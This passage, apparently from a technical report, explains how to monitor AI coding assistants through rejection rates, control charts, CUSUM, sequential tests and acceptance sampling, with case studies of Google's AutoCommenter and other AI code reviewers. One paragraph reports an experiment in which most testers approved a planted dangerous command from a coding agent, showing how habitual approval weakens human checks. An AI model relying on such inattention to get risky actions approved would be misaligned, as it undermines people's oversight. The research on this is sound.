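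Two more studies found that the closure of a pull request is weak evidence about its code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 600 rejected agent pull requests and traced 22% of the rejections to the code itself. In 38%, no person had meaningfully engaged with the pull request before it closed. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that 67.9% of the rejected pull requests in its sample had no clear feedback explaining the rejection.

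A merge is also an ambiguous sign of acceptance. Of 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 56 (15%) were merged only after the agent revised its work in response to a reviewer or the reviewer added corrections. A team could count such edits as partial rejections, but, as with completions, a draft that needs correcting may still have saved work.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no review. People took part in reviewing only 16%, and AI reviewers handled the rest of the reviewed ones. Of the human comments, 28% were instructions to an AI agent rather than reviews. This study and the one by Peralta and colleagues both use AIDev, a collection of pull requests by the agents of 2025. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the proportions may be different now.

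### Doubled output and a flat revert rate

A team can also check later whether a change was reverted, meaning undone by another change. A revert can expose a fault that the original reviewer missed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked reverts among 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

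Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests, and their share did not rise among developers who started using AI. The share of pull requests that developers merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues consider this change slight, but it means the unmerged share grew from 9% to 15%.

Review changed much more. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before.

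There was so much less human review that the merge rate no longer meant what it had in 2024. The revert figures are more informative, but He and colleagues treat them only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because many defects don't lead to a revert and reverts reveal little about how easy the code will be to maintain.

Rapid growth can also make the revert share look too low. The company's total output of pull requests tripled in a little over a year, or about 9% growth a month. If a revert typically comes one month after the faulty change, April's reverts correct March's smaller output, but the calculation divides them by April's larger output. A true revert rate of 2% would then appear as about 1.8%, or as 1.2% if faults take six months to surface.

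Developers may also fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they can't tell whether the fixes were to old code or new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

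### Approval as a habit

The growing number of silent approvals could mean that the code needed no comment, or that reviewers had stopped reading it closely. If approval becomes a habit, the rejection rate falls while quality stays the same or gets worse. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this among 400 GitHub users who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth.

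Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. They argue that if reviewers had merely come to trust the agents, approvals would have risen but reviewers would have inspected the code just as carefully. Instead, comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because better code would also lead to more approvals and give reviewers less to comment on. The researchers had no measure of code quality over time, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

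Approval of agents' work rose between January and June, while approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% to 29.1%. Reviewers had evidently not become more lenient in general. But improvement in the agents would explain the rise just as well as reviewers' habit of approving their work.

If reviewers were paying less attention, their comments might also have become vaguer. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) checked this on the same set of reviews in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments were about as long, as varied in vocabulary and as technically specific as before, and just as likely to request something concrete. A team that waited for vaguer comments as an early warning would have missed the rise in approvals.

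The drop in review at the company that doubled its output looks more like overload than leniency towards AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, the AI-authored ones were as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared human review rates in the open-source repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points below the rate for others. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests another user-mix effect, with a few very productive contributors accounting for the gap.

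The evidence for habit is stronger where people approve many small requests in quick succession. Claude Code can ask permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject only 3% of these requests, compared with 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Most commands are probably harmless, so we should expect a low rejection rate. But in a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully review most or all of their agents' code also said they often approve at least one type of action without looking closely.

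An experiment can show whether users approve requests because the requests are harmless or because the users aren't paying attention, if the experimenter knows which requests are dangerous. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Some of this decline may be because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Even so, the setting alone probably doesn't explain such a low refusal rate.

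Inattention on this scale would barely change the overall rejection rate. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, catching all of the dangerous requests instead of 13.6% of them would raise the rejection rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. To measure attention, a team has to plant known faults among the real outputs and count how many of them users catch.

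## Setting an alarm: a worked example

A control limit takes into account the number of ratings behind a rate, unlike Google's fixed 10% limit for Tricorder. In this invented example, two teams run the same AI assistant. One team receives 2,000 ratings a day and the other 200. Over a period when the assistant worked well, each team's users rejected 8% of the outputs they rated. Then a change makes the assistant worse, and the true rejection rate rises to 10% for both teams.

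### From baseline to control limit

Even if the assistant stays the same, the measured rate won't be exactly 8% every day. The standard error is the typical distance that chance moves it. To derive it, count a rejection as 1 and any other rating as 0, and let *p* be the true rejection rate, which is then also the average. A rejection lies 1 − *p* above the average and has probability *p*. Any other rating lies *p* below the average and has probability 1 − *p*. The average squared distance, called the variance, is therefore

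p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging *n* independent ratings divides the variance by *n*. The standard error is the square root of the result, √(p(1 − p)/n). For the larger team it is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 2,000) = 0.0061, or 0.61 percentage points. For the smaller team it is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 200) = 0.0192, or 1.92 points.

Both teams set their control limit three standard errors above the baseline. The limit is 9.8% for the larger team and about 13.75% for the smaller one. The larger team therefore investigates when it gets 197 or more rejections in a day, and the smaller team when it gets 28 or more.

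The method comes from manufacturing. According to NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the first modern control chart in a memorandum in May 1924. American industry customarily sets the alarm limits at three standard errors, but NIST bases the choice on how much risk of a pointless investigation managers will accept.

The risk of a false alarm is small here. If daily rates followed a normal distribution exactly, an unchanged assistant's rate would exceed the upper limit with a probability of 0.00135, or once in 741 days. Counts of uncommon events have a longer tail on the high side, so false alarms are somewhat more common. The exact binomial probabilities give one in about 580 days for the larger team and one in 362 for the smaller. But a team that watches 20 segments, each with 200 ratings a day, should expect a false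 alarm about every 18 days.

### How long each team waits

At a true rate of 10%, the larger team expects 200 rejections a day, and its alarm goes off at 197. The probability of reaching 197 on any one day is about 60%. When the daily probability of an alarm is *q*, the average wait is 1/*q* days, so this team's average detection delay is 1/0.60, or about 1.7 days.

The smaller team expects 20 rejections a day and needs 28 to trigger the alarm, which happens on 4.3% of days. Its average wait for an alarm is 1/0.043, or 23 days. (The normal approximation gives 26 days.) The wait varies a lot, with a 26% chance of no alarm after 30 days.

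The two teams' delays are closer when measured in extra rejections instead of days. The worse assistant causes 40 extra rejections a day at the larger team, for an average of about 67 before the alarm. At the smaller team it causes four a day, for an average of about 92. If the smaller team has fewer users, its longer delay does little more total damage than the larger team's. If it has as much traffic but a tenth as many people click, each recorded rejection represents ten times as many bad outputs, and the delay does much more damage.

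The smaller team could pool ten days of ratings, which would give it the larger team's limit of 9.8%. It would then wait an average of 1.7 ten-day periods, or about 17 days, for an alarm, and longer if the change came in the middle of a period. It could also add rules that trigger an alarm on patterns, such as two out of three days beyond two standard errors. The well-known Western Electric rules catch small shifts sooner, but NIST warns that on a chart with limits on both sides, they raise false alarms from one in 371 points to about one in 92.

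### Adding up small excesses

A daily limit uses only the latest day's figure. As Bourazas, in *SPC slides 7*, explains, that works well for large, abrupt shifts but throws away useful information from the recent past. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of how far each measurement exceeds the baseline. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gives the update formula in this form:

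Uᵢ = max(0, Uᵢ₋₁ + Xᵢ − μ₀ − K)

Here Xᵢ is today's measurement, μ₀ is the baseline, and Uᵢ₋₁ is yesterday's total. K is an allowance the team subtracts every day, usually half the shift it wants to detect. The alarm goes off when U exceeds a threshold, H, which is often four or five standard errors.

For the smaller team, the baseline is 16 rejections a day and the shift to catch is four, so K is 2. The standard error is 3.84 rejections, and five of those make H about 19. Each day the team adds that day's rejections to its total, subtracts 18, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. On a day with only 150 ratings, it would subtract 13.5, again 9% of the ratings. The table shows one possible run of days, in which the assistant gets worse at the start of day 5.

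| Day | Rejections out of 200 | Rate | Rejections minus 18 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 7.0% | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 9.5% | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 8.0% | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 6.5% | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | 21 | 10.5% | +3 | 3 |
| 6 | 18 | 9.0% | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 24 | 12.0% | +6 | 9 |
| 8 | 19 | 9.5% | +1 | 10 |
| 9 | 16 | 8.0% | −2 | 8 |
| 10 | 23 | 11.5% | +5 | 13 |
| 11 | 20 | 10.0% | +2 | 15 |
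| 12 | 17 | 8.5% | −1 | 14 |
| 13 | 22 | 11.0% | +4 | 18 |
| 14 | 21 | 10.5% | +3 | 21 (alarm) |

No day comes near the daily limit of 28 rejections, but the total exceeds 19 on day 14, the tenth day after the change. While the true rate is 8%, the total tends to fall by two a day. It can't go below zero, so a run of good days can't lower it enough to hide a later decline. At 10%, the total rises by two a day on average, so it takes about ten days to reach the threshold, compared with 23 days for the daily limit.

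The running total also helps with diagnosis. It was last at zero on day 4, so the team should look for something that changed around day 5. That date is only a clue. In an example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, the total leaves zero at the second observation and never returns, although the real shift comes at the eighth. The team can also estimate the new level by dividing the total by the number of days since day 4 and adding the result to 18, which gives 18 + 21/10 = 20.1 rejections a day, or just over 10%.

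For measurements that follow a normal curve, the same chapter reports that a chart with three-sigma limits takes an average of 43.9 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while a CUSUM takes 10.4. The CUSUM also has fewer false alarms, one in 465 observations instead of one in 370. The gap in detection time is narrower for the smaller team because a 10% rate varies more from day to day than an 8% rate, which makes single days more likely to exceed the limit. For a large shift of three standard deviations, the ordinary chart is slightly faster, at 2.0 observations against 2.6, so many factories run both.

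Raising H reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of monitoring for models that predict patients' risks, tried thresholds of four, six and eight standard deviations. In one group of patients the highest threshold gave no false alarms, but the study warns against choosing it for that reason, since a degraded model would keep scoring patients during the longer delay. Average delays can also make a high threshold look better than it is, because the averages in *KAISEN* exclude runs in which the monitor never detected the change. The study recommends no default and tells users to weigh the harm from delay against the work of reviewing false alarms.

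Machine-learning engineers often know this method as the Page-Hinkley test. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, their literature hardly discusses how much the measurements normally vary. This matters when a team copies a threshold from elsewhere. The smaller team's H, as a rate, is 9.6 percentage points. If the larger team used the same H, its CUSUM would take about ten days to react. With an H of five of its own standard errors, or 3.0 points, it would take under four.

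### Repeated looks at a significance test

Suppose the larger team releases a new version. Every morning it tests whether the rate across all ratings since the release differs from 8%, and it plans to stop as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, explain why this is a mistake. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if nothing has changed. Stopping at a p-value below 5% limits false alarms to 5% only if the team looks once, at a sample size it chose in advance.

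Each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests on accumulating data share most of their ratings, so the probability grows more slowly, but a team that tests after every rating and never stops is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if nothing has changed. Johari and colleagues found that the false-alarm rate can already be more than twice the intended rate by 10,000 observations.

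Simulations in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) show a larger effect. In the simulated surveys, none of the tested features influences people's choices, and a test is run after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The ordinary test gave a false positive at some point in about 35% of the simulations, while a test designed to be run repeatedly did so in fewer than 5%.

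The team also checks a control chart every day, but it sets the chart's limit by how often it can tolerate a false alarm over months of checks. If the smaller team tested each day's ratings separately at the 5% level, it would get a false alarm about every 20 days instead of once a year.

A sequential test allows for repeated looks by measuring evidence differently. In its simplest form, the team keeps a ratio of how probable the ratings are at a 10% rejection rate to how probable they are at 8%. The ratio starts at 1. Each rejection multiplies it by 0.10/0.08, or 1.25, and each other rating multiplies it by 0.90/0.92, or about 0.978. If the true rate is still 8%, the average multiplier is

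0.08 × 1.25 + 0.92 × 0.978 = 1

so on average the ratio doesn't grow. A quantity that can't be negative and whose expected value stays at 1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check after every rating, stop when the ratio reaches 20, and keep its overall false-alarm probability at or below 5%. If the new version's true rate is 10%, the ratio reaches 20 after roughly 1,200 ratings, which is six days for the smaller team.

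CUSUM is closely related to the sequential test. Taking logarithms turns the test's multiplication into addition, and after rescaling, the daily update is the number of rejections minus 17.9, very close to the 18 in the table. But CUSUM restarts whenever the evidence falls below its starting point, because the change could come on any day. With these restarts, it will eventually raise a false alarm. With CUSUM, a team can choose the average number of days between false alarms, but it can't keep the lifetime probability of a false alarm at 5%. The sequential test suits a question with a definite starting point, such as whether a new release is worse than the old one.

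Teams seldom know in advance that the new rate will be 10%. Johari and colleagues recommend a version of the test, the mixture sequential probability ratio test, that averages the ratio over a range of possible changes. In their simulations, misjudging the spread of likely changes by a factor of ten lengthened the average test by less than 5%, and misjudging it by a factor of 1,000 doubled the average length. A commercial A/B testing platform began using the method in January 2015.

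A team can also decide in advance when to check the results and make each test stricter to compensate, as clinical trials do. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes such schedules as typically infeasible for online experiments. It recommends confidence sequences, which are ranges for the true value that the team updates as data arrive. With a 95% sequence, the probability is at least 95% that every range in it contains the true value, so the team can check whenever it likes. However, if a team will wait for a fixed number of ratings and check only once, an ordinary test is more likely to detect a real change.

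### When the assumptions fail

The standard error above assumes that ratings are independent, but one person often gives several. Suppose the smaller team's 200 daily ratings come from 40 users who give five each, and the correlation between two ratings by the same user is 0.3. This multiplies the variance of the daily rate by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, which raises the standard error from 1.92 points to 2.85. The limit of 13.75% is then only two standard errors above the baseline, and an unchanged assistant would exceed it about once every six or seven weeks instead of once a year. The team could count only one rating per user per day, or raise the limit to 16.5%.

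Weekly cycles cause more trouble for the larger team. If its rejection rate were 2.3 points higher at weekends, a swing as large as the one in Copilot's acceptance rate, the increase would exceed the team's 1.8-point margin on most Saturdays and Sundays. The same swing would fall within the smaller team's wider margin. Separate baselines for working days and weekends solve most of the problem.

Other small differences between days, such as those caused by a holiday or a popular new feature, also matter more as the number of ratings grows, because the standard error from the formula shrinks while the real differences stay the same size. It is safer to estimate the spread from the daily rates themselves. Each day's rate is a single measurement on what NIST calls an individuals chart. The team averages the absolute differences between successive days' rates and divides by 1.128 to estimate the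 standard deviation.

The baseline is also an estimate. If the smaller team measured it over five days, or 1,000 ratings, its standard error would be 0.86 percentage points. A baseline one standard error too low, at 7.1%, would put the limit at 12.6% and cause a false alarm about every 100 days. After 30 days of ratings, the standard error would be 0.35 points.

If the assistant was already performing badly when the baseline was measured, more data won't correct it. If a fault present from the start caused a quarter of the rejections, the rate would stay at 8% and the chart would show a stable process. NIST treats this as a separate problem, since "in control" means only that a process is statistically predictable, and its average may still be unacceptable. The team has to examine outputs to judge whether 8% was good enough.

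### Passing or failing a batch

Suppose the assistant has translated 5,000 help pages overnight, and the team has to decide whether they are good enough to publish. With acceptance sampling, the team draws 60 pages at random, has people inspect them, and publishes the batch if at most two are defective. A control chart is little use for this decision because it detects changes in the error rate, so an assistant that always makes mistakes in 5% of pages would rarely set off an alarm.

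NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* shows how to calculate the probability that a batch passes, by adding the probabilities of each permitted number of defects. If 2% of the pages are defective, the probabilities of zero, one and two defects in the sample are

0.98⁶⁰ + 60 × 0.02 × 0.98⁵⁹ + 1,770 × 0.02² × 0.98⁵⁸ = 0.298 + 0.364 + 0.219 = 0.881

where 1,770 is the number of ways to choose two pages out of 60. The batch passes about 88% of the time. The same sum gives the other rows of this table.

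| Share of pages that are defective | Probability that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 2% | 88% |
| 3% | 73% |
| 5% | 42% |
| 10% | 5% |

The plan distinguishes batches with 2% defects from those with 10% fairly well, but a batch with 5% defects has a close to even chance of passing. A pass also leaves the actual defect rate quite uncertain. If two of the 60 pages are defective, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 11.5%.

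How a team handles failed batches affects both its workload and the quality of the output. Suppose people check every page of a failed batch and correct the faults. At a 2% defect rate, 11.9% of batches fail, so the team inspects an average of 60 + 0.119 × 4,940 pages per batch, or nearly 650, even though the work is good. The average share of defective pages after inspection never exceeds about 2.3%, whatever the assistant's defect rate, because very good batches contain few faults to begin with and very bad ones nearly always fail and get corrected. This limit assumes that reviewers find every fault, but they will probably miss some as they tire over 5,000 pages.

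A sequential plan can shorten the inspection. One NIST plan for distinguishing a 1% defect rate from a 10% rate passes a batch if the first 24 items have no defects, while the equivalent fixed plan requires 52 items.

Sampling plans depend on what counts as a batch. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, another textbook chapter, repeats a standard definition under which the items in a batch must have accumulated in uniform conditions. Suppose the assistant switched to a worse model at midnight, so that 2,500 pages had a 2% defect rate and the next 2,500 had a 10% rate. A sample from the whole night's work would still pass about 29% of the time, and when it did, the team would publish about 250 defective pages from the second half. The team should therefore treat the two halves as separate batches.

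### After an alarm

An alarm doesn't show what caused it, and NIST advises teams to prepare an action plan that guides the engineer through the response. For an AI assistant, it is sensible to start with the checks that take little effort and could make later ones unnecessary. But if the alarm is severe, such as when the rate has doubled overnight just after a release, the team should roll back first and investigate afterwards.

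The team first checks the logging. On a normal day the smaller team records 16 rejections and 184 other ratings, a rejection rate of 8%. If an app update lost 40 of those 184, the rate would rise to 16 out of 160, or 10%, even though users' opinion of the assistant hadn't changed. The team would see fewer ratings but no drop in the number of outputs shown.

The next possible cause is a change in the traffic mix. If users reject 6% of answers to short requests and 14% of answers to long ones, the overall rate rises from 8% to 10% when long requests grow from a quarter of the rated outputs to half. Weighting the new rates for short and long requests by their old proportions, as in the Copilot example with novices and experts, removes this effect. The alarm may still deserve a response, because users who now bring longer tasks get worse service than the old average suggests.

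If neither check explains the rise, the team compares versions of the model and of the other parts of the system. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several other places where drift can occur, including the retrieval system that supplies documents, the tools the model uses, and the policy on what it refuses. The team can narrow the search by looking for changes made around the day the running total left zero. If an old and a new version are both still in use, the team can compare their rejection rates over the same days, as GitHub does in its A/B tests. But the team needs about 3,200 ratings for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 8% and 10% with an ordinary test at the 5% significance level. The larger team collects that many in just over three days, but the smaller team takes a month. The smaller team would do better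 to run the same saved requests through both versions and have people compare the answers.

People then read a fresh random sample of outputs, including outputs that nobody rated. The days that caused the alarm stood out partly by chance, so rereading only those days would make the problem look worse than it is. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) describes a procedure that gathers data as fast as possible after a CUSUM alarm, until the alarm clears or the process stops. The smaller team could draw 100 outputs from before day 5 and 100 from afterwards, shuffle them, and hide the dates from the reviewers. This sample is too small to measure a two-point rise reliably, but it may well reveal a new kind of mistake.

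The team decides what to do only after that. If it understands the fault, it can fix it. If a release is clearly to blame but the reason is unclear, rolling back is usually quicker. After a fix or a rollback, the team can restart the CUSUM at half the threshold instead of zero to detect a failed repair sooner. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this head start cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while making false alarms only slightly more frequent.

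Resetting the baseline is right when the higher rate has an acceptable explanation, such as a lasting shift to harder requests that the assistant handles as well as before. NIST recommends changing control limits only for a compelling reason, because frequent changes defeat the purpose of comparing the present with the past. If the larger team accepted 10% as its new baseline without finding a cause, its limit would move to 12%, and a second unexplained reset could take it to 14%. Keeping the original 8% on the chart makes these increases easier to notice. If the checks find nothing and the rate returns to 8%, the alarm was probably false, and the team should keep the 8% baseline.

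## Google's AutoCommenter: from a poor rating to human review

A control chart does not flag a rate that is poor but steady. Google had this problem in early 2023 with AutoCommenter, a language model that comments on code during review. Almost half of the ratings for its comments were negative, and that share had levelled off. Google found the causes by having developers reread several hundred of the comments.

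### A reviewer that cites best-practice pages

Google has hundreds of pages of advice on writing good code for some programming languages, and human reviewers often link to these pages in their comments. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google trained a model to do this, using about 800,000 examples from past reviews. The model reads a source file and returns a position in the code, the address of the page whose advice the code violates, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. AutoCommenter then posts a short summary of the page with a link.

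Google released AutoCommenter in stages. About 3,000 volunteers began using it in July 2022, half of all developers got it in July 2023, and the rest followed in October. Anyone in a review can give a comment a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and reviewers also have a "Please fix" button like Tricorder's. Google counts a thumbs-up or a "Please fix" as positive and a thumbs-down as negative, and computes a "useful ratio":

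positive comments / all comments with feedback

One minus this ratio is the rejection rate among rated comments, which can only cover comments that AutoCommenter posts. To protect developers' trust, Google at first posted only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.98. The team read several hundred results and found that about 80% of the predictions below that threshold were also correct. Users could not have reported this because they never saw those predictions. Google then set a separate threshold for each best-practice page.

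### Outdated advice on Python imports

Within days of the release to volunteers, users filed a large number of problem reports, many about comments that cited a single page. The page gives advice on Python imports, the commands that make code from elsewhere available to a program. Python 3.9 had changed the standard source for some type names, and Google updated its advice in early 2022. But many of the model's training examples predated this update, so AutoCommenter kept giving the old advice.

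This is concept drift, because the correct comment had changed even where the code had not. A chart of the useful ratio would have been little help in finding it, because the advice had changed months before the volunteers started, and even a baseline from their first weeks would have included the fault. The users' reports were more informative because so many of them concerned the same page.

Google's team wrote filters that suppress a particular piece of outdated advice when the source code matches a pattern. Removing the outdated examples and retraining the model would have meant regenerating the data, then evaluating and releasing a new version. In the meantime, Google would have had to switch AutoCommenter off or let it keep posting bad advice. A filter works immediately and doesn't affect other comments, but it doesn't teach the model the new advice, and somebody has to notice each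 change in advice and write a filter for it. Vijayvergiya and colleagues expect the problem to recur as languages and libraries evolve.

### Fifteen developers rate the comments again

After several months the useful ratio was stuck at around 54%, and Google wanted 80% before a wider release. Either many of the comments were bad, or the users who chose to rate them were unusually harsh. In April 2023 the team recruited 15 developers from partner teams to rate about 370 comments that users had already rated. These developers saw the code and the linked page but not the users' ratings, which might have influenced them. They judged whether each comment was correct and whether they would act on it as the author of the code, and they could explain their ratings.

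The raters found 60% of the comments useful, compared with 54% for users on the same comments. Users may have been a little harsh, but the raters still rejected two comments in five. The two totals don't show whether raters and users rejected the same comments. The groups could have agreed on anywhere from 14% to 94% of them, and would have agreed on about 51% if each had assigned its verdicts at random in the same proportions. A team that repeats the exercise should also count the matching verdicts.

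The raters' explanations were more useful than their score, because they revealed patterns the team could fix. One page covered several guidelines for working with a Python style checker, so an author might not know which one a comment referred to. One comment told authors not to add configuration flags to library code, although some libraries need flags and reviewers don't enforce the rule in old code. The model had also learned to recommend the C++ function `push_back` over `emplace_back`, and did so even where `emplace_back` was the right choice. Some comments were correct but not worth the trouble, such as a request to add a missing full stop. The comment's summary, which AutoCommenter extracted automatically from the page, often didn't explain how the advice related to the code.

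The study identified 17 pages that produced comments developers couldn't act on. Without those pages, the useful ratio on past comments would have been 66% according to users and 74% according to the raters. The rise in the raters' figure means the 17 pages accounted for at least 19% of the sample, or about 70 comments, even if all of them were bad. AutoCommenter has since cited 330 different pages, so a small part of its advice caused much of the dissatisfaction.

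Both figures are probably a little optimistic, because Google recalculated them on the same comments it had used to choose which pages to suppress. A page can get several bad ratings by chance, and suppressing it then improves the old score more than it will improve future ones. New ratings are a fairer test. The team suppressed the 17 pages and five similar ones that the raters hadn't covered, and revised the summaries of all frequently cited pages. The useful ratio then reached the 80% target. That still leaves a rejection rate of 20%, twice Google's limit for Tricorder's checkers.

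Google next ran an A/B test in which a random half of its developers had AutoCommenter. It found no statistically significant change in how long reviews took, how much time developers actively spent on them, or how many rounds of comments they needed. Coding speed improved slightly. Google concluded that AutoCommenter did no harm and released it to everyone.

### The comments nobody rated

Users gave explicit feedback on about 10% of AutoCommenter's comments in code review and 2% of those it showed in the code editor. Hovering over a comment in the editor displays its full text, and users did this for about half of the comments there, so many people read comments without rating them. At a useful ratio of 80%, about 8% of review comments would have a positive rating, 2% would have a negative one, and 90% would have none.

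Google therefore used code changes to estimate how many comments developers resolved. For 6,000 comments, it compared the version of the code that received the comment with the version that the developer eventually merged. In 50% of cases, the model no longer made the same comment on the corresponding lines. The team then read a random 40 of those cases and found that in 80% the author's change had directly resolved the issue. Multiplying the two gives the estimate:

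0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40

The small sample makes the estimate imprecise. For 32 cases out of 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%, which puts the resolution rate between 33% and 45%. The true rate could also be somewhat higher, because the team only read cases where the comment had disappeared. If an author fixed the problem but the model still made the comment, Google counted the comment as unresolved.

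A 40% resolution rate is compatible with an 80% useful ratio. If the unrated comments were as good as the rated ones, developers left about half of the useful comments unresolved, but the unrated comments may have been worse. Human reviewers' comments often go unresolved too. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* reports that in one week of July 2025, Atlassian engineers resolved 44.45% of comments from human reviewers, only 5.8 percentage points more than for the AI reviewer.

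### Acceptance figures from newer reviewers

The best comparison is probably with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, because it measures correctness and acceptance separately. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's AI code reviewer, which has more than 12,000 weekly users. Every day, people check a sample of its live comments, usually no more than 10%, and calculate precision, the share that are correct. Likes and dislikes are too sparse to be more than supplementary evidence. To measure acceptance, ByteDance tracks an "Outdated Rate", the share of comments seen by developers whose flagged lines later change.

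For Go code, the Outdated Rate stayed around 15% for ten weeks while precision improved. In week 14, ByteDance began removing rules that did badly on these two measures, and by week 18 the Outdated Rate had reached 26.7%. The rate for human reviewers at ByteDance is between 35% and 46%. The company decides whether to keep a rule using 14 days of data and benchmarks of about 65% precision and a 25% Outdated Rate.

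A rule with high precision and a low Outdated Rate may be correct but pointless. For example, BitsAI-CR objected to an unexplained number 100 in the code, as the Go style rules recommend, and the developer clicked dislike. But a low Outdated Rate doesn't always mean that a rule is unimportant, a weakness Amazon also found in its fix rate. Developers changed the code after 32% of comments about spelling but only 12% of comments about SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a database. SQL injection made up only 0.08% of the comments, so the 12% may rest on a few dozen cases. Even so, dropping such a rule just because developers rarely follow it would be reckless.

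Atlassian's reviewer uses a second model to choose which comments to post, based on a prediction of whether each comment will lead to a code change. Atlassian trained the first version of this model on about 10,000 comments from a limited number of code repositories. When the company extended the reviewer to all of its repositories, the model's performance drifted, and the resolution rate fell from about 40% to 33%. The rate recovered after Atlassian retrained the model on about 53,000 comments from the wider range of code. Google could fix its problem faster, with a filter, because the fault concerned one piece of advice, while Atlassian's model had to be retrained for many unfamiliar repositories.

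The resolution rate hardly changed when Atlassian replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the comments. That is reassuring, but a model that selects which comments to post can keep the rate steady even when the writing gets worse, by posting fewer comments. A team that uses such a model should also track how many comments are posted on each change.

OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers change their code after 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments, and that more than 80% of reactions to its comments are positive. The gap is at least 27 percentage points, compared with about 40 for AutoCommenter.

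| Reviewer | Positive share of ratings | Comments followed by a code change | The same for human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCommenter (Google) | 80% | about 40% | – |
| Codex reviewer (OpenAI) | over 80% | 52.7% | – |
| RovoDev (Atlassian) | few ratings | 38.7% | 44.5% |
| BitsAI-CR (ByteDance, Go only) | few ratings | 26.7% | 35–46% |

The rates in the table can't be ranked against each other because the companies measure them differently. Google's 40% excludes changes unrelated to the comment, while ByteDance counts any later change to the flagged lines. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) notes that applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing the underlying problem are three separate events. The rate of closed discussions could be high simply because developers close them to tidy up before merging. Some comments also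 don't request a change. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* examined 79 comments that cited one of the reviewer's rules at the Japanese company GA technologies, and 45 of them requested no change.

### How the choice to rate distorts the rate

Published rejection rates vary even more. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), a study of the AI reviewer CodeRabbit, found that developers rejected 56.3% of 31,073 reviews. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers mark less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. These rates come from different products and users, and they also have different denominators. The CodeRabbit study includes only reviews that received feedback, while Anthropic's figure is a share of all findings.

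Suppose 1,000 people each use an assistant once, and 100 of them (10%) are dissatisfied. If 10% of dissatisfied users and 2% of satisfied users leave a rating, the team receives 10 negative ratings and 18 positive ones. The rejection rate is then 1% of all outputs, or 10/28 = 36% of rated outputs, and neither is close to the actual dissatisfaction rate of 10%. The second error is selection bias, which arises when the cases in a sample differ systematically from those outside it.

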